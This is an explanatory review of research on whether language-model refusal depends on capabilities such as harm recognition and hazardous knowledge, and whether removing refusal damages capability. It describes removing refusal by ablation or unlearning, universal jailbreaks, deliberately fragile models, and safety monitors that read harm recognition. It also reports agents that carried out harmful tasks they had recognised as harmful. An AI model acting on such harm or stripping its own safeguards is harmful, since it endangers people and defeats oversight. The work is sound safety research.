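# One-way dependence between safety behaviour and capability in language models

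## What it means for refusal to need a capability, and for a capability to need refusal

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers give the models behind chat assistants further training so that they decline some requests. A safety behaviour is something a model does that limits harm, and the most familiar one is refusal, which means declining a harmful request. The same network produces both refusals and everything else the model can do, including whatever a harmful request calls for.

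A model's refusals may depend on its capabilities, but not the reverse. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of toxins, the model might become worse at refusing requests about them because it can no longer recognise what the requester is after. Removing the refusal might leave all of that knowledge intact.

The idea that refusal needs a capability is a hypothesis. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, raise it as a worry about keeping dangerous material out of training data, because a model might have to know the material to respond to it properly. They point to earlier work on toxic language, in which models that had seen less toxic text were harder to align on toxic queries. But refusal without such knowledge also seems possible, since a receptionist who knows no chemistry can turn away a caller who wants the recipe for a nerve agent.

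### How a model comes to refuse

Language models are trained in two phases. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Preference training may follow, using pairs of answers in which one is better than the other, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers that the model itself produces. Developers can teach refusal in more than one of these ways. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares plain imitation, imitation of answers that include written reasoning before the safety decision, and training on preference pairs.

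Refusal accounts for a small share of the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the training of an open model family from the research institute Ai2. For the reasoning model with seven billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, or weights), the fine-tuning set holds about 2.27 million prompts, of which roughly 90,000, or 4%, come from three safety collections. The preference set has about 12,000 safety prompts among 200,000. Each of its pairs compares a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, so the two answers differ more in quality of reasoning than in whether they refuse or comply.

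In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how safety behaviour changed across the training stages of OLMo 3. They gave successive versions of the model the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and had another model judge the answers. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. The non-reasoning variant gave unsafe answers to 3.0% after fine-tuning and 3.9% in its finished version, so most of the change came with fine-tuning, the imitation stage. The base model's other answers were not all refusals, since the judge counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave substantive help, and a rambling continuation gives none.

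The boundary between the phases is a little blurred. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that some pretrained models already refuse to a degree, which they take as a sign that those models had received some alignment training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found only a weak precursor of the finished model's refusal in the base version of OLMo 3. This is consistent with a case study in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), in which the finished version of a Llama model still refused after the removal of the component associated with refusal in the base version.

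### What researchers measure inside a model

The network has a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token of text. In the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3, this vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer adds to the vector from the layer below, based partly on the activations of earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of a request can carry information about the whole request.

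A direction is a line in this space of activations that researchers take to carry a concept or a decision. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, obtained one for harm by averaging the activations of harmful requests, averaging those of harmless ones, and subtracting:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The subtraction always yields some direction, so researchers need to test whether that direction represents what it is named for. Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction to the activations of harmless requests and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. This moved its answers towards yes, while adding a refusal direction instead generally did not.

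Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A single direction is often not enough to represent a concept. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses eleven refusal directions, and Reblitz-Richardson represents moral content by a subspace, which is the span of a few directions. He builds it from three collections of moral and neutral texts.

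A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's activations. If a probe separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, the activations contain information that distinguishes them. But later layers may not use that information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, and the probe may have picked up another feature that correlates with harm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions on the model to confirm them.

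Every intervention needs a readout, the quantity the experimenter measures before and after. A readout can be behavioural, such as a test score or a refusal rate, which Zhao and colleagues compute by counting stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". It can also be internal, such as how far an activation extends along the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes internal from behavioural readouts because an activation can shift without changing what the model writes.

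### Three meanings of "capability"

One example request in Reblitz-Richardson's paper is "Help me plan how to embezzle funds from my employer without getting caught." Its harmless counterpart is about handling the employer's funds honestly and keeping clean records. At least three things that people call capability are relevant to the harmful request.

Hazardous knowledge is the facts and skills needed to carry out the request, such as where bookkeeping controls are weak and what auditors look for. Harm recognition is the model's internal distinction between this request and its harmless twin. General competence is performance on ordinary tasks, including tests of moral judgement, reasoning and factual knowledge.

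Refusing this request plausibly requires no hazardous knowledge, because the wording reveals the intention. The model does need some way to tell the request from its twin, or it would refuse both or neither, though a crude reaction to the word "embezzle" could be enough. It also needs the general competence to parse the sentence and write a coherent reply. It is much less clear whether it must be able to judge that theft is wrong.

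The answers can differ in the other direction too. A model learns bookkeeping before it learns the refusal, and may well keep that knowledge after the refusal is gone. Harm recognition is also distinct from refusal. Zhao and colleagues found models accepting requests that their activations placed among the harmful ones, and refusing harmless requests that their activations placed among the harmless. The harmless requests that models refuse are typically innocent questions with an alarming word in them, like how to kill the lights in a room.

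Whether refusal needs hazardous knowledge can depend on how the request is worded. Another of Reblitz-Richardson's examples is a request that doesn't sound alarming: "Help me structure cash deposits so they stay under the reporting threshold." A model with no information about why banks report large deposits, or about how people evade the reports, would probably treat it as a question about household finance. Refusal may need the hazardous knowledge here, because the model would use it to recognise the harm. An experimenter who tests only blatant requests could find no dependence and wrongly assume the same is true of veiled ones.

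A model that gives no usable instructions may lack the hazardous knowledge, or it may only be unable to write it out. Orgad and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights, after which their models largely stopped producing harmful answers but could still explain why a request was harmful. Further training on harmful examples restored much of the harmful output, so a good deal of the knowledge must have survived. Different measures of a model's behaviour also need not change together. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026), the same intervention reduced harm detection, task ability and refusal by different amounts.

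### Four ways the dependence can run

Behaviour-on-capability dependence is how much removing the capability reduces the safety behaviour, and capability-on-behaviour dependence is how much removing the safety behaviour reduces the capability. Both come in degrees, so researchers define directed scores for them, but treating each as either present or absent gives four cases.

If refusal works like a word filter, refusal and capability don't need each other. A model that declines any request containing "embezzle" would still do so if it could no longer do bookkeeping. Removing the filter would leave its bookkeeping ability unchanged.

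If refusal depends on harm recognition the way an alarm bell depends on its sensor, the dependence is one-way. A model that can't recognise harm can't refuse harmful requests, but a model that has stopped refusing can still recognise harm. This is a problem for safety because a model can lose refusal without losing anything else.

The opposite arrangement, in which the capability needs refusal but refusal does not need the capability, is unlikely to arise by accident, and someone would have to build it. For example, a model could be designed to answer chemistry questions correctly only while its refusal component is intact, so that tampering with the component would make the answers wrong. If the model refuses requests based on their wording alone, it would still refuse them after losing its ability to do chemistry.

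Refusal and a capability need each other when a model uses the same component for both. For example, if it uses the same few directions for moral judgement and for deciding whether to refuse, damaging one ability also damages the other. This may be partly true of Llama-3.1-8B, since Reblitz-Richardson found that removing its refusal also made its moral judgements somewhat less accurate.

A single model can fall under several of these cases, because the case depends on the capability in question. Its refusal might need harm recognition, not need hazardous knowledge, and share parts with moral judgement. The statement that refusal is "separable from capability" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the capability and the direction of dependence. The two directions are separate quantities, so an experiment that removes refusal and leaves the knowledge intact does not show what would happen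 to refusal if the knowledge were removed.

### Three senses of "need"

So far "need" has meant that one thing fails when the other is gone. People also use the word for a weaker and a stronger relation, and each requires a different kind of experiment.

In the weaker sense, refusal needs a representation if the current model uses that representation when it refuses. Interchange patching tests this. The experimenter runs the model on the embezzlement request and on its honest twin, copies part of the activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the refusal readout shifts towards that of the run they came from. If copying only the harm direction shifts the readout towards refusal, the decision uses the information along that direction. Reblitz-Richardson did this in OLMo 3 with 42 pairs of requests, increasing the copied part of the moral subspace from one direction to sixteen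 and measuring both refusal and moral judgement with the same patches.

Measuring the angle between two directions cannot replace this experiment, because one signal can depend on another even when their directions are nearly perpendicular. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model in which the harm signal lies in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies refusal grows towards the late layers and is almost perpendicular to it. A late layer can take the harm signal as input and write its output along a new direction, and the cosine between the two would still be near zero. Reblitz-Richardson similarly warns that the lack of overlap between two directions in his own measurements does not show that refusal uses none of the moral content.

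Ablation tests whether refusal needs a representation in the ordinary sense, meaning that removing the representation while all else stays fixed makes refusal fail. The experimenter removes a component of the activations or a set of weights, compares the readout before and after, and repeats the intervention on a random component of equal size as a control. Orgad and colleagues liken their version to the study of brain lesions. They conclude that the weights they removed were necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights collapses.

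Ablating a direction does not always show whether a model uses it to refuse. A model may use its harm direction on every request and still refuse after an ablation removes it, because the model can rely on a cruder cue such as the word "embezzle" instead. An ablation can also stop the refusals by breaking something else, which is why the condition "all else fixed" matters so much.

In the strongest sense, refusal needs a capability if a model that lacks the capability cannot be trained to refuse. Testing this requires a model without the capability. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on text with medical content filtered out. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. They then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones,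 and counted how often the models refused new questions of both kinds.

The order of training nearly settles whether a capability needs refusal in this strongest sense. Base models acquire their knowledge before anyone trains them to refuse, so knowledge does not need refusal to form. Knowledge could still come to depend on refusal later, if post-training rearranged the network so that the two shared parts. Only an experiment that removed refusal from the finished model would show whether this had happened.

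The difference matters most to anyone who plans to remove knowledge from a model. A model that has learned a lot of chemistry might use it to recognise disguised requests, and its refusals would then fail without that knowledge. Another model that never saw the chemistry might learn to reliably refuse any request phrased in unfamiliar terms. The second model shows that refusal can be trained without the knowledge, but it doesn't show that the first would still refuse if a developer deleted its knowledge and left its refusal training unchanged.

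## Which direction a robustness claim requires

Claims about how robust refusal is rarely come with a direction attached. Yet only capability-on-behaviour dependence, where losing the refusal damages the capability, would deter a person who holds the weights and wants the refusals gone. Five common claims require quite different things of the model:

| Claim | Dependence it requires | Result that would count against it |
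|---|---|---|
| Nobody can remove refusal without making the model useless | Capability-on-behaviour, for hazardous knowledge and general competence | Refusal goes, and the model answers as well as before |
| Refusal holds for unfamiliar or disguised requests because it rests on understanding | Behaviour-on-capability, for harm recognition that draws on many cues | Recognition weakens, and refusal of disguised requests stays the same |
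| A model without hazardous knowledge is safe even if it stops refusing | Neither, though behaviour-on-capability dependence becomes a cost | The model regains the knowledge cheaply |
| A monitor that reads harm recognition still works after refusal is lost | No capability-on-behaviour dependence, for harm recognition | Refusal goes, and the monitor's accuracy falls |
| More capable models refuse better | Behaviour-on-capability, for general competence | Competence rises, and refusal does not improve |

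### Taking out the refusal, or the knowledge

Anyone who claims that removing refusal makes a model useless has to say for what. A person who wants help with a crime needs the model to have hazardous knowledge and enough general competence to write it out. If removing refusal also damaged the model's moral judgement, that person would lose nothing they need.

The evidence on hazardous knowledge and competence runs against the claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 adds indirect evidence from closed models. The institute found a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets past a model's safeguards for a range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those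 of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This evidence is indirect because a jailbreak gets round a refusal without removing it, but if the knowledge were usable only while refusal was working, the answers should have been much worse.

A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, can be made without a robustness claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model could help with serious harm if it had no safeguards. It argues that the safeguards will stay in place because of the developer's own procedures and because no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. This argument relies on the developer keeping control of the weights, so a developer who published them would instead need evidence that the model's capability depends on its safety behaviour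 or that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge.

Clymer and colleagues call the latter approach "shaping" capabilities, as opposed to "gating" them with refusals and monitors. Shaping requires that the knowledge is really absent and that nobody can easily put it back. It doesn't require dependence in either direction, because a model can't output knowledge it doesn't have.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text on biology that has dangerous as well as beneficial uses. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the kind of text the filter had removed. This was more than ten times the resistance of the post-training defences they were compared with, and filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.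 But the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could supply the knowledge missing from their weights.

When safety behaviour depends on capability, filtering out knowledge can weaken refusals. If a filtered model needs the missing knowledge to recognise a veiled request, it won't refuse, and a search tool will supply the facts. The retrieved page might make the danger obvious, though, which would give the model a second chance to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues could not test for this problem because their models had no formal instruction tuning, and so no trained refusals to measure. Their evidence shows that the knowledge is absent and how long it stays absent under attack, but not whether safety behaviour depends on capability or capability on safety behaviour.

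O'Brien and colleagues discuss the same drawback that worries Rathi and Radford. Two other 2025 papers, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, found that filtering out toxic or other harmful text sometimes left models less robust to certain attacks after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model needs to understand harm in order to resist it when the harm involves propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, but not when it involves precise scientific facts. If they are right, a developer could filter out hazardous facts without weakening refusal much, but testing this would require training a filtered model to refuse.

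Official assessments are cautious about how well missing knowledge protects a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats filtering as a way to make open-weight models more resistant to tampering, but says it is still unclear how to estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering.

### Refusing requests the model has not met before

If understanding lets a model refuse disguised requests, its refusals must depend on a capability that still works when the wording changes. A word filter depends on its ability to spot the word "embezzle", so a synonym gets past it. A model that recognises harm from many cues can still refuse, because some cues remain when the disguise hides the rest.

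Reblitz-Richardson's results match what the claim predicts. He wrote requests that keep a similar form while the intent gets worse, from planning a monthly budget to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. OLMo 3, whose refusal uses little more than a single harm direction, refused only about 17% of the worst requests. Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusal uses much broader moral content, refused nine out of ten requests in a similar test. But the two models also differ in their training data and developers, and nobody has yet taken one model and varied only how much moral content its refusal uses.

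A refusal rate alone cannot support a robustness claim. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) covers encoded requests. If a model answers an encoded harmful request, the encoding may have kept it from recognising the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and failed to act on it. The first failure calls for more or better safety data, and the second calls for a repair to how later layers use the harm signal. The paper's attempt to distinguish the two with a probe did not meet its own standard of evidence and was withdrawn. High refusal rates are also ambiguous, because a model that refuses every encoded request gets a perfect score on the harmful ones without understanding any of them.

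A model may also recognise that a task is harmful and carry it out anyway. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, on tasks where the harm becomes clear only from facts on different screens. The agents carried out between 18% and 51% of the harmful tasks. When asked about the tasks separately, they had answered "STOP" to 81–89% of the ones they went on to complete. Having the agents consider whether to stop before acting reduced harmful actions by 11.5 percentage points when they reasoned in writing, and by 5.3 when they did not. Better understanding would not have helped much here, because in most of the failures the agents had already recognised the harm.

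### Monitors and more capable models

One-way dependence helps a monitor that reads the model's recognition of harm, such as the Latent Guard that Zhao and colleagues propose. If recognition doesn't depend on refusal, the monitor can keep flagging harmful requests after the model has stopped refusing them.

An example comes from *SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that decide token by token how much of the network to run. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.946, meaning it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 95% of the time. In two cases the probe strongly identified a request as harmful, but altering one later decision about what to run changed whether the final answer was safe.

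This is the easy case for a monitor, since a change in later layers cannot alter the activations that the probe has already read. Retraining that removes refusal is a greater concern for a developer who relies on the monitor, because it can change the earlier layers as well. The recognition also has to be accurate enough to be worth monitoring. Without written reasoning, the agents in *SEAM* answered "STOP" to 62–73% of the harmful tasks but also to 38–44% of their harmless twins. A probe might do better than these verbal answers, but a monitor with that many false alarms would be hard to use.

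The UK AI Security Institute found very little evidence that more capable models are more robust to attacks, although a model that understands more should plausibly recognise more disguised requests. Across models, scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters much more. For two leading systems released six months apart, its testers needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one and over seven hours for the other.

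However, a comparison across companies cannot replace an ablation, because differences in spending on safeguards could hide a strong dependence of refusal on competence within each model. Even a strong trend would not show what happens when safeguards are removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with and without their safeguards and found that the difference in dangerous capability grows with model size. A larger model may refuse more skilfully and still be more dangerous than a smaller one once its safeguards are removed.

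### The gate model

Showing that refusal draws on deep understanding doesn't establish that refusal is hard to remove, though people often infer one from the other. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) makes a version of this inference. It argues that a model must identify the harmful meaning of a request before it can refuse, and that this is consistent with the overlap other researchers have found between safety-related and utility-related weights. But the premise is about what refusal needs, while the overlap matters for what removing refusal would damage.

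A small causal model with invented numbers separates the two. Let $r$ be the strength of harm recognition and $g$ the strength of a gate, the link that turns recognition into refusal. Both run from 0 to 1. The model refuses harmful requests at the rate

$$F = 0.95\,r\,g$$

Recognition also feeds other tasks, like explaining why a request is harmful or sorting posts for a human moderator. On these the model scores

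$$T = 0.40 + 0.50\,r$$

where 0.40 is the score it would get with no recognition at all. The intact model has $r = g = 1$, so it refuses 95% of harmful requests and scores 0.90 on the other tasks. Removing recognition sets $r$ to 0. Refusal falls to zero and the other tasks fall to 0.40, so behaviour-on-capability dependence is as strong as it can be. Cutting the gate sets $g$ to 0. Refusal again falls to zero, but the other tasks stay at 0.90.

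Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, describes real models in much the same way. He studies how post-training produces political censorship and divides the process into detecting a concept, routing it through a learned policy, and generating an answer. But a gate can lead to something other than refusal. In one model family he studied, refusals fell to zero over three generations while slanted answers rose to their maximum. A falling refusal rate can therefore mean that training has redirected the gate, and an experimenter who counts only refusals would think the gate was gone.

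The depth of the understanding does not affect how hard the gate is to cut. Suppose recognition consists of ten cues, each contributing a tenth of $r$, and a disguise hides three of them. A gate that reads all ten still produces refusals at a rate of $0.95 \times 0.7$, or about 67%, while a gate that reads only one produces none if that cue is hidden. Reading many cues helps a lot against disguises, but with $g$ at 0 both models refuse nothing and still score 0.90 on everything else.

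### When the inference goes through

Now suppose the gate shares six of its ten parts with recognition, which also has ten parts. Each part of the gate contributes a tenth of $g$. Removing a shared part lowers both $r$ and $g$ by a tenth.

| Model | Change | $r$ | $g$ | Refusal rate | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gate | None | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Separate gate | Recognition removed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
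| Separate gate | Gate removed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Six shared parts | None | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Six shared parts | Recognition removed | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Six shared parts | Only the gate's four private parts removed | 1 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Six shared parts | Whole gate removed | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Ending refusal completely now lowers performance on the other tasks by 0.30. If the gate shared all ten parts, the drop would be 0.50, the same as from destroying recognition outright. With ten shared parts, removing only five takes $r$ and $g$ to 0.5 and refusal to about 0.24. This eliminates three quarters of the refusals and half of what recognition contributes to the other tasks.

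Whether sharing protects refusal also depends on how the gate's parts connect. The table assumes that they work side by side, each carrying some of the signal. If the signal instead had to pass through the four private parts one after another, removing any one of them would end refusal and leave the other tasks at 0.90, so the six shared parts would give refusal no protection.

What settles the matter is the cheapest change that ends refusal. If $T_0$ is the intact model's score on the other tasks, the price of removal is

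$$c^{*} = \min_{i\,:\,F(i) = 0} \bigl[\,T_0 - T(i)\,\bigr]$$

where $i$ ranges over every change that someone could make to the model. Showing that refusal needs recognition establishes the result of one such change, the removal of recognition, which happens to be very expensive. It puts no floor under the others. The inference from "deep" to "hard to remove" therefore needs an extra premise, that there is no separable link: every change that ends refusal also does serious damage to the understanding.

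This premise is demanding because it has to hold at every point between recognition and the first word of the refusal, including where the model turns the same understanding into a refusal in one case and an explanation in another. It also has to hold under retraining, which can remove refusal and repair some of the damage at the same time. Ordinary training gives no particular reason to expect this, so some researchers try to build in the missing dependence deliberately.

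### Evidence on separable links

Two papers come close to asserting the premise. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for parts of the weights and activations that belong to safety alone. The subspaces that strongly affected behaviour amplified both useful and harmful behaviour, and harmful and useful prompts activated overlapping regions. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* tested whether safety regions identified from different datasets converge, and concluded that safety is unlikely to sit in separable subspaces or consistently identifiable regions.

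Both are evidence of entanglement, which makes it harder for a developer to protect safety by freezing one region of the weights. They are weaker evidence for the premise that no easy change to the model removes its safety behaviour. A search that finds no separable region may have used the wrong method, and a single easy removal would refute the premise for that model. The overlap between harmful and useful prompts also concerns the inputs to the decision to refuse, while the premise concerns the path from recognising a harmful prompt to refusing it.

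Such a removal exists for OLMo 3. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated its refusal direction, refusal on his test fell from 0.25 to 0, while accuracy on moral judgements fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. Llama-3.1-8B looks more like the model with shared parts. Removing its refusal lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.604, while matched random controls left it at about 0.747. This drop of about 15 points is only an upper bound on $c^{*}$, because another way of removing refusal might lower accuracy less. The loss was also in moral judgement, which a person seeking dangerous instructions would not miss.

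Other findings suggest where a separable link might lie, but they do not test removing it. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, refused and answered requests differ only modestly along the harm axis, by at most 0.95 standard deviations. The change that accompanies refusal is large, and its size grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. In *SafeDepth*, a single activation from a harmful request replaced the corresponding one in a harmless request. The model took on some of the framing of a refusal while still dealing with the harmless task, so the tendency to refuse can transfer without the rest of the request.

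An auditor can't estimate $c^{*}$ from the model's refusals. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, deliberately built fragile versions of three small models. The fragile versions refused direct harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals, and a fixed probe could not distinguish the two. A small, targeted disturbance of their activations made the fragile versions comply with 54–86% of harmful prompts, against 3–48% for the originals. Random disturbances of the same size produced at most 12% compliance. Jiang and colleagues claim only that refusal rates and fixed probes would fail to reveal such a model, not that ordinary training produces one.

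Reblitz-Richardson thinks refusal is easy to remove from OLMo 3 because it uses so little of what the model understands, and he proposes training models whose refusal uses more. He leaves open whether this would make refusal harder to remove. In the gate model, such training would help with disguised requests, but removing refusal would still not reduce capability unless the training also merged the gate with the parts used to assess requests. Llama may be partly merged in this way, but its refusal could still be removed.

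## Removing one thing and checking that only it is gone

To measure a dependence, an experimenter removes one thing from a model, leaves the rest alone and sees what fails. The removal can happen in the training text, in the finished weights, or in the activations while the model runs. This choice determines which sense of "need" the experiment tests and whether the information is gone. If a method only keeps knowledge out of the model's answers, refusal may still use that knowledge, and the experiment will then miss the dependence.

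| Method | What it changes | Question about refusal it can answer | Does it delete the information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The training text | Can a model without the capability learn to refuse? | Yes, as far as the filter catches it |
| Unlearning | The weights of a finished model | Does refusal fail when the capability goes? | Often it only hides it |
| Linear erasure (LEACE) | The activations at a chosen layer | Does refusal fail when the capability goes? | Only what a linear probe could read there |
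| Projection | One subspace of the activations | Does refusal fail when the capability goes? | Only in that subspace |
| Interchange patching | Part of the activations, copied from another run | Does the current model use the information? | No, it replaces it |

### Filtering and unlearning

Filtering the training data gives the cleanest deletion, because the model never learns the material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the resulting model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. However, filtering requires training a new model and leaves no fixed baseline for comparison. Two models trained on different text differ in many ways, and any refusal training that follows will adapt to the gap in the filtered model's knowledge.

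Unlearning is further training meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. The simplest version, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse, so that the model becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text. It takes much less compute than filtering, and it modifies the model whose refusals are in question rather than replacing it. But the training objective only penalises producing the text, so a model can learn to stop producing it and still keep the knowledge.

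Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, argue that training often turns weights that had not contributed to the harmful output into suppressors, while leaving the weights that encode the knowledge largely intact. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of "spurious unlearning neurons". To prevent it, Li and colleagues restrict how much training can change the weights that did not originally promote the output, which forces it to dismantle the ones that did.

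Suppose a model uses its knowledge of banking in the middle layers to recognise a veiled request about cash deposits. If unlearning suppresses that knowledge only in the last layers, the model will fail a banking test and still refuse the request. An experimenter would conclude that refusal doesn't need the knowledge, although the model used it to refuse. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) suggests this mistake is plausible. Across several unlearning methods and three benchmarks, it found that the knowledge mostly remained in the hidden layers and that the output stage had become insensitive to it.

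### Projection and linear erasure

Projection removes the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace:

$$h' = (I - a\,BB^{\top})\,h$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the columns of $B$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace. Multiplying $h$ by $BB^{\top}$ gives the part of $h$ inside the subspace, and $a$ sets how much of that part to remove. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, used this formula to test whether removing the subspace for one kind of refusal affects other kinds.

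Take an invented concept, "seaside", in a model whose activations have only two numbers. Its direction is $b = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, and a text about a beach holiday has the activation $(10,\ 5)$. The text's seaside score is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 5 = 10$. Full removal, with $a = 1$, gives

$$h' = \begin{pmatrix}10\\5\end{pmatrix} - 10\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4\\-3\end{pmatrix}$$

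and the new score is $0.6 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 3 = 0$. With $a = 0.5$ the result is $(7,\ 1)$ and the score is 5. With $a = 2$ the result is $(-2,\ -11)$ and the score is $-10$, which reverses the concept instead of removing it.

Even a score of zero may not be neutral. If seaside texts score about 10 and mountain texts about 4, projection leaves both at 0, which is lower than mountain texts normally score. Later layers could treat this low score as a strong signal.

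Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such interventions on a common scale. They take a pair of texts that differ only in the feature of interest, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta$ along the direction, and assign a dose to any value $v$ that an experimenter sets:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of $+1$ corresponds to the original text, $-1$ to its opposite, and 0 is neutral, with no information about which of the two it is. If the beach text scores 10 and its mountain partner 4, then $m = 7$ and $\Delta = 4 - 10 = -6$, so setting the score to zero is a dose of about $-2.3$. This is more than twice as far from neutral as the dose of $-1$ from swapping in the mountain text. Ahmad and colleagues point out that replacing a value with the dataset's average, or with the value from another text, also gives each pair a dose the experimenter did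 not choose.

LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", works relative to the average activation instead of zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the formula as

$$h' = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together, $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ undoes that variation, and $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept. In the example, if the two kinds of text are equally common and the activations vary equally in all directions, LEACE moves both texts to a seaside score of 7. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the usual way of erasing a concept by steering is a special case of LEACE, for activations that average zero and have equal, uncorrelated variation in every dimension.

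LEACE is designed to make the smallest average squared change to the activations that prevents any linear classifier from using them to predict the concept better than it could by ignoring them. *LEACE* (2023) also derives a version that allows an even more precise edit when the experimenter knows each text's correct label. But both versions remove only the linear relationship, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that a nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept.

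Projection and LEACE are better suited to removing a signal, such as harm recognition at one layer, than to removing a body of facts. They clear a subspace of the activations but leave the facts in the weights, so a later layer may retrieve them.

### Interchange patching

Interchange patching helps an experimenter find out what the current model uses, because it replaces a signal with one that the model produced for another request. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes versions that swap whole layers, attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) or single neurons, and treats many of these as special cases of swapping a subspace.

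A patch can still create an effect that the network would not normally produce. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which a model had to complete a sentence with the correct name. Patching one direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7%, whereas patching the entire activation at the same place reduced it by 123.6%. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed. The smaller patch may have had the larger effect because it activated a dormant pathway. An experimenter who finds that a harm direction controls refusal should therefore also patch the whole activation and compare the effects.

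### Checking the removal

The most basic check is whether the score for the targeted behaviour or knowledge fell to its floor, which is zero for a refusal rate and 25% for a multiple-choice test with four options. A fall in the score is weaker evidence if the measure is crude. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), an ablation in Gemma-2-9B-IT reduced refusals of questions about the model itself from 100% to 35%, as measured by a classifier that looks for stock phrases. As judged by a second model, formal refusals fell only from 65% to 40%. Polite deflections rose from 35% to 50%, and Gemma disclosed hardly any more than before.

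Tests of knowledge can mislead in a similar way. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, for five unlearning methods, multi-step reasoning questions recovered more of the erased knowledge than direct questions did in most of the models it tested. A model can fail the direct questions and still have much of the knowledge.

Testing whether the information is still there requires a newly trained probe, because a projection may remove exactly the direction the old probe reads while leaving the concept readable in another. For knowledge, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* trained a small decoder to write out the erased answers from the hidden activations, which is harder than picking one of four options. A powerful decoder could learn the answers during its own training, so it should be tested on facts it has not seen.

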